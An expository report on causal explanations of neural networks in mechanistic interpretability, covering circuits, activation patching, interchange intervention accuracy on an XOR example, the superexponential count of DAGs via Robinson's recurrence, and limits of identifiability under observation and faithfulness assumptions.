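# The number of possible causal graphs and the limits of causal explanations of neural networks

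## What does a causal explanation of a neural network claim?

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs are good, so nobody decides how the network produces them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training. Its researchers look for the internal parts that produce a behaviour and how those parts depend on one another. They usually present their findings as a causal graph, with nodes for the parts and arrows for the dependence.

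The number of possible causal graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of nodes, and often more than one graph passes the usual tests. How much this matters depends on what someone means to claim by drawing one.

### The network as a causal model

In the plainest kind of network the arithmetic comes in layers. A layer is a row of units, or neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. That number comes from the layer before: multiply each earlier activation by a weight, add up the products, and pass the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network of this kind as three equations:

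H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers (layers between input and output), and Y is the output. The network's computational graph has a node for every neuron and an arrow for every connection. Language models have more elaborate parts, mainly attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small layered networks like the one above. They can be drawn as graphs in the same way, and the researcher can choose how much of the model each node represents.

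No path of arrows in this graph leads back to its start, so it is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A DAG records only which nodes depend on which. Adding a function for each node that computes its value from its parents' values gives a structural causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a neural network as such a model, in which "the compute graph is the causal graph". The network's inputs are the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and its activations and outputs are the endogenous variables, whose values follow from the inputs.

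Such a model is causal, and more than a flow chart, because it also covers interventions. Intervening on a node means replacing its function with a constant and running the rest of the computation. The arrows into the node no longer have any effect, while the arrows out of it carry the new value forward. Such experiments are expensive and often impossible in medicine or economics, but anyone who has a network's weights can intervene on any node exactly, with a few lines of code.

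### Why the wiring explains so little

Every trained network comes with a complete and correct causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts". But these facts don't provide much understanding. As *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) points out, the graph of a densely connected network typically has an arrow from each node in one layer to each node in the next. Two such networks with the same layer sizes would therefore share the same graph, even if one recognised cats and the other priced houses. They would differ only in their weights, which are what the researcher was trying to understand.

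A full trace of the network's computation on a single input is no better as an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this trace a "straightforward explanation". The trace is always available and amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output, but it is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

(One can err in the other direction too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any black box has a trivial causal model with a single hidden variable, whose function is the entire network. That model is correct and very short, and it tells nobody anything.)

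A useful explanation lies between these extremes. It is a smaller graph, with fewer nodes and simpler functions, together with the claim that this graph captures how the network produces some behaviour. Researchers know the wiring exactly, but the smaller graph is a hypothesis and can be wrong. According to *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, a sparse graph can describe a densely connected network when the inputs come from a narrow context, such as pictures of cats. The explanation then holds for that context but may fail outside it.

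The functions matter as much as the arrows. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents its results as attribution graphs, whose arrows record how strongly one node influenced another. These graphs show where information flows, but nobody can compute the output from them without going back to the original network, so the paper describes its explanations as incomplete.

### Circuits

The simplest way to get a smaller graph is to remove most of the computational graph. A circuit is a subgraph that the researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The standard example is a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

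*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes the usual test of a circuit. Researchers run the model on the normal sentence, but on every edge outside the circuit they substitute the activations from a corrupted sentence, one that elicits very different behaviour. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit passes. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, so the test often corrupts nearly all of them. Circuit fidelity is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under this test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version called circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

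Fidelity alone is easy to achieve, because the whole network is a circuit with no error. Researchers therefore also ask for minimality, meaning that every node in the circuit is necessary. McGrath and colleagues knocked out single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later layer often increased its own contribution, partly compensating for the loss. A component can therefore contribute to a behaviour and still look unnecessary when a researcher removes it alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* accounts for such backups by checking, for each node, whether removing some set of other nodes makes that node matter. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a further criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit to include every component the model uses for the behaviour. Researchers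 test completeness by knocking out the same parts in the circuit and in the full model and checking whether the two still behave alike.

The basic tool in much of this work is activation patching: replace an internal value with the one it takes on another input. Asiaee describes a common way to score it. Take a clean prompt and a corrupted one, run the model on the corrupted one, and copy in the clean activations at the component under study. With some measure of the behaviour in hand, the recovery is

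(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score),

cut off below 0 and above 1. A recovery of 1 means that restoring this one component brings back all of the clean behaviour.

The claim that a component affects a network's behaviour is weaker than it may sound. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who makes a language model refuse requests by overwriting some of its activations. The experiment supports the claim that intervening on those activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they are *the* refusal mechanism. Asiaee therefore separates claims about a component's effect from the claim that some simpler model responds to interventions as the network does. People generally want an explanation to give them that simpler model.

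### A running example: XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two bits A and B and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute it. Here are two ways such a network might do the job:

- *either but not both*: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- *one without the other*: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

| A, B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
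|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms agree on every input, so observing the network's outputs can't distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate steps, which an interchange intervention tests using a base input and a source input. We run the algorithm on the source input and record the value of one node, then run it on the base input with that node fixed at the recorded value.

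Suppose we intervene on the OR node in *either but not both*, with base (0,0) and source (1,0). The intervention changes the OR node from 0, its value on the base, to 1, its value on the source. The AND node still receives two zeros and stays at 0. The output is therefore 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1, whereas it would be 0 without the intervention.

Suppose a researcher claims that some group of neurons plays the role of the OR node. The claim requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher can then use the algorithm to predict that copying those neurons' activations from a run on (1,0) into a run on (0,0) should make the network output 1. Copying activations between runs in this way is called activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues propose to treat as a synonym for "interchange intervention". *Inducing Causal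 Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines having a particular causal structure as satisfying a set of statements about what would happen under interventions.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matched interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With four possible inputs, there are 16 pairs of base and source for each node. Suppose the network really runs *one without the other*, and the researcher has mistaken the neurons carrying A AND NOT B for the OR node. The intervention above would not expose the mistake, since the network would output 1 there too. Base (1,1) with source (1,0) would expose it, because *either but not both* gives 0, as its AND node is still 1, while the network gives 1. Over all 16 pairs the two agree on 10, for an IIA of 0.625. This slightly overstates the support for the hypothesis, because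 in four of the ten the base and the source are the same input, so the patch changes nothing.

So the same neurons cannot perfectly match both nodes. But different groups of neurons in one network might each match a node of a different algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues found two rival XOR algorithms that both fitted the same trained network perfectly.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when every matching intervention has a matching effect. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example built by hand. Its algorithm takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether those two answers agree. In the network, two neurons of the first hidden layer compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the first two bits are equal,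 so the alignment map for "the first pair is equal" is computed from these two neurons and returns 1 if their values are equal. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, and the map ignores it. *Causal Abstraction* proves that any such map amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging some of their values.

### Two senses of "faithfulness", and what "identifiable" means

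Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean circuit fidelity, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) also applies the word to IIA. The word has a different meaning in causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from data. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that data are faithful to a DAG if every conditional independence in the data corresponds to a separation in the graph (roughly, no open path between two variables once certain others are held fixed). The converse, that every separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the data, is the causal Markov condition.

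*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) notes that faithfulness in this sense can fail through cancellation. If X raises Y by one unit directly and lowers it by one unit through Z, X and Y look unrelated in the data even though two paths connect them. Because "faithfulness" can mean either a score given to an explanation or an assumption about how the data were generated, this report uses *circuit fidelity* for the score and *faithfulness condition* for the assumption.

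Two more terms come from statistics. Joshi and colleagues use "equivalence class" to mean a set of hypotheses that the available interactions with the model can't distinguish. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely, or at least determine its equivalence class. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which two internal nodes copy the same input bit and the output is the OR of the two copies. The output is still correct if either node is switched off. The circuits with only the left node, only the right node and both nodes all have perfect fidelity, so they form one equivalence class on that test. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between left and right. Interventions on single nodes resolve the ambiguity in favour of the circuit with both nodes.

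### Circuit first or algorithm first

According to Méloux and colleagues, a full explanation has to give both the algorithm (the *what*) and its place in the network (the *where*). Researchers can start with either one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction for the field as a whole, between working out what given components do and looking for the components that fill a given role.

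Starting with the *where* means finding a circuit and then interpreting it. For the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the candidate if it still computed XOR on its own. They then went through its neurons layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fit the activations. The same activations can fit different gates. For example, a neuron with activation 0 on (0,0), 1 on (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 on (1,1) is an OR gate if the boundary between "off" and "on" is 0.5, and an AND gate if it is 1.5. In larger networks, it is also unclear which parts to use as the nodes of an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and attention heads are poor candidates because they tend to respond to several kinds of feature at once.

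Researchers who start with the *what* first write down an algorithm, such as one that computes *either but not both* using an OR node and an AND node. They then search the network for neurons that could correspond to each node, using IIA to measure success. The interpretation is fixed before the search begins, but researchers must choose which algorithms to try. Méloux and colleagues say that no systematic method exists for choosing them, and that earlier work proposed a few candidates by hand.

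## How many candidate graphs are there?

Whether researchers start with a circuit or an algorithm, they pick one explanation out of many. The explanations available to a method make up its hypothesis space. To see how large this space can get, suppose we know which n parts of a system matter but not how they depend on one another. Any DAG with those n nodes is then a candidate.

The nodes have names, so A → B and B → A are different graphs. Two nodes allow three DAGs, these two and the one with no arrow. Three nodes form three pairs with three options each, which makes 27 combinations. Two of these are cycles through all three nodes, one in each direction, so 25 DAGs remain. Four nodes give 729 combinations, and removing the ones with cycles by hand becomes tedious.

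### Robinson's recurrence

In the early 1970s the mathematician R. W. Robinson found a formula that does the weeding. (*Acyclic Digraphs and Eigenvalues of (0,1)-Matrices* credits Richard Stanley with counting DAGs independently.) It is a recurrence, meaning that it computes a(n), the number of DAGs with n nodes, from the numbers for fewer nodes:

a(n) = sum over k from 1 to n of (−1)^(k+1) · C(n,k) · 2^(k(n−k)) · a(n−k)

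Here a(0) = 1, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes out of n.

The derivation relies on the fact that every DAG has at least one node without parents. If every node had a parent, one could follow the arrows backwards forever. Since there are finitely many nodes, the walk would eventually return to a node it had already passed, forming a cycle, which a DAG cannot contain.

Next, we count the DAGs in which k chosen nodes have no parents (others may have none either). The remaining n−k nodes can form any DAG among themselves, which gives a(n−k) possibilities. Each of the k chosen nodes may or may not send an arrow to each of the n−k others, so there are k(n−k) yes-or-no choices and 2^(k(n−k)) possibilities. None of these arrows can complete a cycle, because no arrow leads back into the chosen nodes. There are C(n,k) ways to choose the k nodes.

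The total for k = 1 is too large, since it counts a DAG with two parentless nodes twice, once for each of them. Subtracting the total for k = 2 corrects this. But a DAG with three parentless nodes has now been added three times and subtracted three times (once for each pair of those nodes), so the total for k = 3 must be added. Continuing with alternating signs, a method called inclusion-exclusion, counts every DAG exactly once. *Counting acyclic and strong digraphs by descents* (Archer, Gessel and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general formula with the same idea, by counting in two ways the pairs of a DAG and a subset of its parentless nodes.

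For three nodes, with a(1) = 1 and a(2) = 3, the recurrence gives

a(3) = 3·4·3 − 3·4·1 + 1 = 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

One can watch the corrections at work here. According to OEIS's *Triangle read by rows*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, 15 of the 25 DAGs have one parentless node, 9 have two and 1 has three. The 36 is 15 + 2·9 + 3·1, and the 12 is 9 + 3·1. For four nodes,

a(4) = 4·8·25 − 6·16·3 + 4·8·1 − 1 = 800 − 288 + 32 − 1 = 543.

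The encyclopedia's main entry on the subject, OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, lists the values that follow:

| Nodes | DAGs | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 543 | 21.7 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 53.9 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 129 |
| 7 | 1,138,779,265 | 301 |
| 8 | 783,702,329,343 | 688 |
| 9 | 1,213,442,454,842,881 | 1,548 |
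| 10 | 4,175,098,976,430,598,143 | 3,441 |

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor at every step, as when a population doubles each year. Here the factor itself keeps growing. That is what "superexponential" means: whatever constant c one picks, a(n) eventually overtakes c^n. For large n the count approaches

a(n) ≈ n! · 2^(n(n−1)/2) / (0.574 · 1.488^n).

In the formula, n! is the number of ways to order n nodes, and 2^(n(n−1)/2) is the number of graphs whose arrows all run forward in a given order. Their product counts each DAG once for every order it fits, so the formula divides by a denominator that is approximately the average number of orders per DAG. For ten nodes, this average is about 31, and the formula gives 4.18 × 10^18, which matches the exact count to three figures. For twenty nodes, the formula gives 2.3 × 10^72. *Acyclic Digraphs and Eigenvalues of (0,1)-Matrices*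 prints 0.474 in place of 0.574, which OEIS lists as a typo; using 0.474 would overestimate the count by about a fifth.

### What restrictions save

If the order of the nodes is known, arrows can only run from earlier nodes to later ones. Cycles are then impossible, and each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of nodes either has an arrow or doesn't. This leaves 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible graphs, or about 3.5 × 10^13 for ten nodes.

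Fixing the order of ten nodes reduces the number of possible DAGs by a factor of about 119,000. This is less than 3.6 million, the number of ways to order ten nodes, because most DAGs fit several orders. Kuipers and Moffa (2012) point out in *Uniform random generation of large acyclic digraphs* that a graph with no arrows fits all n! orders of its n nodes, while a graph with as many arrows as possible fits only one.

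Another common restriction caps the number of parents each node may have. With four nodes, a cap of two excludes exactly 100 of the 543 DAGs, as Orden (2026) notes in *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) on n labeled nodes*. (Any one of the four nodes could have three parents, and the other three nodes can form any of 25 DAGs.) The reduction grows quickly with the number of nodes. For ten nodes, Orden counts about 1.2 × 10^14 DAGs under a cap of two, and Orden's companion entry (2026) gives 3.2 × 10^16 under a cap of three. If the order of the nodes is also known, each node can have at most two parents from those before it, and multiplying the options for the ten nodes gives about 1.1 × 10^10 DAGs.

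| Ten-node DAGs | Number | Time to check all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.2 × 10^18 | 130,000 years |
| At most three parents | 3.2 × 10^16 | 1,000 years |
| At most two parents | 1.2 × 10^14 | 3.7 years |
| Known order | 3.5 × 10^13 | 1.1 years |
| Known order, at most two parents | 1.1 × 10^10 | 3 hours |

By comparison, counting DAGs that observation can't tell apart as one candidate reduces the number of candidates by a factor of only about four. This factor is based on figures in *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022), a review of methods for inferring causal graphs from data.

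None of these restrictions stops the growth. With at most two parents per node, twelve nodes allow 6.5 × 10^18 DAGs, more than ten nodes allow without a cap. So at this size, the cap lets us add fewer than two nodes without increasing the number of candidate graphs. It slows the growth considerably for larger graphs, because the number of possible parent sets per node rises with the square of n instead of doubling with every node added.

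A researcher can determine the order from a neural network's wiring, since the computation runs from input to output. The wiring doesn't justify a cap on parents in the same way. In a densely connected network, a cap of two can only be a claim about the smaller graph that is supposed to explain the network. Both XOR algorithms happen to satisfy this cap. But if the right explanation has a node with three parents, a search with a cap of two will never find it, no matter how many experiments the researcher runs.

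### Where the count comes back in a network

Knowing the wiring fixes the order of the nodes and also limits which edges are possible. The XOR network in the running example has nine nodes (2 + 3 + 3 + 1), and nine nodes allow 1.2 × 10^15 DAGs. But the network has only 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 candidate circuits. A laptop can go through them all, so choosing a circuit in a small network is not the main difficulty.

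Real language models are larger. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP. Adding one node for the input and one for the output gives 158 nodes. Each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so it has an edge from each of them. Attention heads use this sum in three separate ways (as "query", "key" and "value"), so each head has three edges from each earlier component. The heads account for 31,320 edges, the MLPs for 1,014 and the output for 157. The total of 32,491 matches the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

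The number of subgraphs is therefore 2^32,491, which has 9,781 digits. This is far more than the number of ordinary DAGs on 158 nodes, which has about 4,000 digits, because an ordinary DAG allows only one arrow from one node to another, while GPT-2's graph can have three from a node to an attention head. Some of the subgraphs amount to the same circuit, because an edge with no path to the output has no effect on it. Hanna and colleagues prune such edges. They also look for small circuits, with 1–2% of the edges, but the number of subgraphs with exactly 325 edges, or 1%, still has 789 digits.

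The number of edges in a model also depends on how detailed the graph is. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a coarser graph of GPT-2 small, at the level of attention heads, with 2,041 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every position in the text. For one version of the John-and-Mary task, this gives the same model about 593,000 edges on average, and more for longer sentences. The number of subgraphs has 615 digits in the coarse graph and almost 179,000 in the fine one, so it makes little sense to speak of a single number of circuits in a model.

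These counts assume that the nodes are already chosen. But each variable in a good explanation may correspond to several units, in which case the researcher also has to decide which units to group together. Three units can be grouped in five ways: all separate, all together, or one of three ways to pair two and leave the third alone. The number of groupings, called a Bell number, is 115,975 for ten units and about 5.2 × 10^13 for twenty. An alignment map may also ignore some units, as in the hand-built example with four bits. Including those maps raises the count for ten units to 678,570.

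An explanation must also specify which algorithm the variables carry out, and counting graphs undercounts the algorithms because a graph doesn't specify which function each node computes. The two XOR algorithms, *either but not both* and *one without the other*, have the same DAG, in which two middle nodes each take A and B as inputs and an output node takes the middle nodes as inputs. A node with two binary parents can receive four different inputs and return 0 or 1 for each, so it can compute any of 16 functions. Three such nodes allow 16³ = 4,096 combinations, and 168 of them compute XOR. Many of the 168 are near-duplicates that swap the middle nodes, flip 0 and 1, or leave one middle node unused. The number of possible functions also grows rapidly with the number of parents. A node with three binary parents can compute 256 functions, and a node with five can compute about 4.3 billion.

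Finally, the researcher has to pick an alignment map from infinitely many. For example, the neuron described earlier fits either an OR gate or an AND gate, depending on the boundary between "off" and "on". Any boundary between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and each one gives a different map. These maps agree on all four inputs and can differ only when an intervention produces an activation between 0 and 1. If a map uses a weighted sum of several neurons, each weight can be any real number. Since counting the maps doesn't help, it is more useful to ask which ones the researcher is willing to allow.

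These choices multiply, because for each grouping, a researcher must still choose among all the algorithms its variables could carry out and all the ways of reading their values from the activations.

### Why a large count need not mean a hard search

The large number of candidate graphs doesn't by itself make the search hopeless. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, yet a good sorting method can sort them with at most 22 comparisons. 21 aren't always enough, because each comparison has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2^21 orders, or about 2.1 million.

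By the same reasoning, a researcher needs at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers to single out one of N candidates, which is the number of bits it takes to name a candidate. For ten-node DAGs this is 62. Kuipers and Moffa describe a one-to-one match between the DAGs with n nodes and the whole numbers from 1 to a(n), so a string of 62 zeros and ones can stand for any ten-node DAG. The number of graphs grows superexponentially with n, but the number of bits grows only about as fast as n²/2. Naming a subgraph of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 bits, one for each edge.

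Computers routinely handle enormous sets of DAGs when the task has the right structure. *Boltzmann sampling and optimal exact-size sampling for directed acyclic graphs* (Gabryelski, Golębiewski and Pépin, 2026) presents a method that draws a DAG with 200,000 nodes at random, with every such DAG equally likely, in about two seconds on an ordinary laptop. The number of such DAGs has about six billion digits.

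Drawing a random graph is easier than finding the right one. A problem closer to finding the right one comes up in some statistical methods, which give each DAG a weight for how well it fits the data and need the sum of the weights of all DAGs. *Fast Multi-Subset Transform and Weighted Sums Over Acyclic Digraphs* (Koivisto and Röyskö, 2020) shows how to compute this sum with a number of arithmetic operations that grows no faster than 2.985^n. For ten nodes, 2.985^n is about 56,000. The bound leaves out a constant factor, but even if that factor is large, the number of operations is far smaller than the 4.2 × 10^18 DAGs on ten nodes. The method works because the weight of a graph is a product with one factor for each node, and each factor depends only on that node's parents. A version of Robinson's recurrence can therefore sum over huge numbers of graphs at once, without examining them individually.

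How hard it is to find the right graph depends on whether the problem can be split into smaller questions that can be answered separately. A lock with six ten-digit dials has a million combinations, and specifying the right one takes the same number of bits however the lock works. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries. If the lock does nothing until all six digits are right, the thief may need all million.

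For some questions about language models the dials do click. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) asks which attention heads in GPT-2 read what other heads have written. There are 28,512 possible connections from head to head, counting the three ways of reading separately. The study tests each connection on its own and keeps 1,051, using a threshold meant to hold false positives to about 5% of those kept. A standard clustering method then sorts the heads into five communities. One of these, with 30 heads, contains all five "induction heads", which earlier work had linked to continuing repeated patterns, and two of the three heads known for supplying the name in the John-and-Mary task. Nobody had to compare 2^28,512 graphs to get there. (The map records communication in general, however, and a circuit has to account for one particular behaviour.)

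A larger graph also doesn't necessarily contain a larger circuit. *Circuit Condensation* trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Qwen3-4B, a newer language model, has 22 times as many candidate edges as GPT-2, but the two models' final circuits were similar in size.

Problems arise when the answer about one edge depends on the others, which happens almost immediately in causal discovery from observational data. Under the faithfulness condition, two variables have an arrow between them exactly when they remain dependent no matter which of the other variables are held fixed. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 sets of other variables to hold fixed, so checking them all takes 11,520 tests. If the order of the variables is known, 45 tests are enough, because each pair needs only one test, with all the other variables that come before the later of the two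 held fixed. Squires and Uhler give a fixed order as an example of something that can simplify the problem dramatically, and needing fewer tests is probably a better reason to want a fixed order than having fewer possible graphs.

In a neural network, the researcher can intervene on any edge directly, but the edges can still interact. In the network with two redundant copies of an input bit, for instance, switching off one node at a time would suggest that neither matters. ACDC is an automated search that removes edges one by one when their removal has little effect. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) object in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that it doesn't capture how edges interact. Hanna and colleagues warn that scoring every edge independently and then assembling a circuit from the scores may be less accurate than ACDC's kind of search.

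Even testing edges one at a time takes a lot of computation in large models. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, and the number of steps ACDC needs is proportional to the number of edges. Testing pairs of edges to catch backups takes far more steps, since even GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs. It also has 5.7 trillion triples, and testing those may still not be enough, because a backup may have more than two backups of its own.

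## What can observation and intervention identify?

Some candidate graphs predict the same result for every test, so no amount of testing can distinguish them. Which graphs these are depends on whether the researcher can only observe the system or can also intervene on it. Statisticians worked out most of the theory for systems whose connections are unknown, such as genes that regulate one another. Neural networks differ from such systems in that researchers already know the connections and computing an activation from an input involves no randomness.

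### Graphs that observation can't tell apart

Two variables are dependent if knowing one helps to predict the other. In the chain A → B → C, A and C are dependent, but once we hold B fixed, knowing A no longer helps to predict C. The reversed chain A ← B ← C has the same pattern, and so does A ← B → C, where B is a common cause. The graph A → B ← C behaves differently. Here A and C start out independent and become dependent when we hold their common effect B fixed. (Rain and a sprinkler may have nothing to do with each other, but if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.)

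In A → B ← C, B is an unshielded collider because two arrows meet there and no arrow links A and C. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same adjacencies (the same pairs of nodes joined by an arrow, in either direction) and the same unshielded colliders. DAGs that share both form a Markov equivalence class. More observational data can't distinguish between DAGs in the same class. For example, P(A)·P(B given A) equals P(B)·P(A given B) by Bayes' rule, so A ← B → C can fit any observational data as well as A → B → C can.

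With three variables, the 25 DAGs fall into 11 classes:

| Adjacent pairs | DAGs | Classes | DAGs per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 in three classes, 1 in the other three |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

With two adjacent pairs, there are three choices for the middle variable and, for each, four ways to point the arrows. One of the four makes the middle variable a collider and is the only DAG in its equivalence class, while the other three share a class. With three adjacent pairs, no collider is unshielded, so all six DAGs are equivalent.

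*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) counts the classes for up to ten nodes by computer. The ratio of classes to DAGs falls from 0.44 for three nodes to 0.30 for five and 0.268 for ten, and it seems to level off near 0.267, or 3.75 DAGs per class. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proves that the ratio approaches a positive constant. It cites simulations that put the limit at 3.94 DAGs per class, but the exact counts fit 3.75 better. At ten nodes, more than a quarter of the classes contain a single DAG, which observation can identify completely.

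An average over all DAGs makes observation look more informative than it is, because most DAGs are dense and people usually hope for a sparse explanation. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved that for sparse random DAGs, where the average number of neighbours per node stays constant, the class size typically grows almost exponentially with the number of nodes. Their proof uses arrows that run from a node without parents to a node with no other parent. Reversing such an arrow changes neither the adjacencies nor the unshielded colliders, so the new DAG is equivalent to the old one. If a graph has 20 such arrows and no two share a node, each can point either way, which gives at least 2^20, or about a million, equivalent DAGs. Jahn and colleagues also showed that if the graphs may include hidden common causes or feedback loops,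 the classes are exponentially large on average even without sparsity.

These problems disappear if we know the order of the nodes. Two DAGs with the same adjacencies and the same order are the same DAG, so each equivalence class shrinks to one member. A neural network's wiring gives us the order, which determines the direction of every arrow.

### How much the faithfulness condition assumes

A researcher needs the faithfulness condition to recover even the equivalence class. This condition holds when every independence in the data comes from the graph and none comes from effects cancelling out. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) reports that the most common defence of the condition is that exact cancellation has probability zero in standard families of models. If the strengths of the arrows are drawn at random from a continuous range, they will almost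 surely not cancel exactly.

Near-cancellation is another matter. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, work through a linear model with three variables and an arrow between each pair:

X₁ = ε₁,  X₂ = a·X₁ + ε₂,  X₃ = b·X₁ + c·X₂ + ε₃

The ε terms are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Suppose b and c are both 0.5 and a is 0.25. X₁ raises X₂ directly, so the two are positively correlated. But holding their common effect X₃ fixed adds a negative correlation, as with the rain and the sprinkler, and because a = b·c the two correlations cancel exactly. A method that tests for independence would then delete the real arrow from X₁ to X₂. If a were 0.26, the method would make the same mistake unless it had enough data to tell a tiny correlation from zero.

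Researchers who want guarantees for finite data therefore assume strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value, whichever other variables we hold fixed. The λ a method needs shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 samples correspond to a λ of about 0.01. Uhler and colleagues found that even at this threshold, a surprisingly large share of models violate strong faithfulness, including those with only ten nodes and an average of two neighbours per node. They also point out that this problem disappears if the order is known. In the three-variable model, a researcher who knows the order only has to check whether a, b and c are zero.

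In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for causal discovery methods that use neural networks to model how variables depend on each other. They generated data from random graphs in which small, randomly initialised neural networks computed each variable from its parents. With six nodes and an average of one neighbour per node, only about half of the resulting distributions were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

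To rule out poor search as the cause of errors, they built a method that scores every DAG on five nodes. It uses a separately trained network for each node and each possible set of parents, with the same architecture as the networks that generated the data. This setting is about as favourable as possible. The method found the right equivalence class for 26 of 90 datasets with 250 samples, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. At 8,000 samples it still got almost a quarter of the edges wrong on average. In ten datasets of that size that they examined more closely, an average of 1.3 wrong graphs scored significantly better than the right one, and in the worst case 11 did.

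Four published methods did worse on larger graphs. With ten nodes, the best method's graphs needed about 17 edge corrections on average, and three of the four methods gained little from having more than 800 samples. Errors were higher where the estimated λ was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.46 over 90 distributions. The correlation is moderate, so weak faithfulness probably explains only part of the failure. The study used only observational data, and Olko and colleagues note that interventions may remove the need for the faithfulness condition.

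### Assumptions about functions

One way to choose between the graphs in an equivalence class is to make an assumption about the model's functions. The usual strategy, according to Squires and Uhler, is to find an assumption that the data can satisfy in one causal direction but not the other.

For example, let X be the roll of one die, and let Y be X plus the roll of a second die. The only possible graphs are X → Y and Y → X, and they are Markov equivalent. Now assume that the effect is some function of the cause plus independent noise. X → Y fits this assumption, since Y − X is a fair die roll whatever X is. Y → X doesn't fit, because X must be 6 if Y is 12 but could be anything from 1 to 6 if Y is 7. The noise would have to vary more for some values of Y than for others, so it wouldn't be independent of Y.

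The published results mostly concern continuous variables. If the functions are linear and the noise is additive, the causal direction is identifiable unless the noise is Gaussian, in which case a linear model fits equally well in both directions. The direction is usually also identifiable when the functions are nonlinear and the noise is additive, or when the model is linear and Gaussian and all the noise terms have the same variance.

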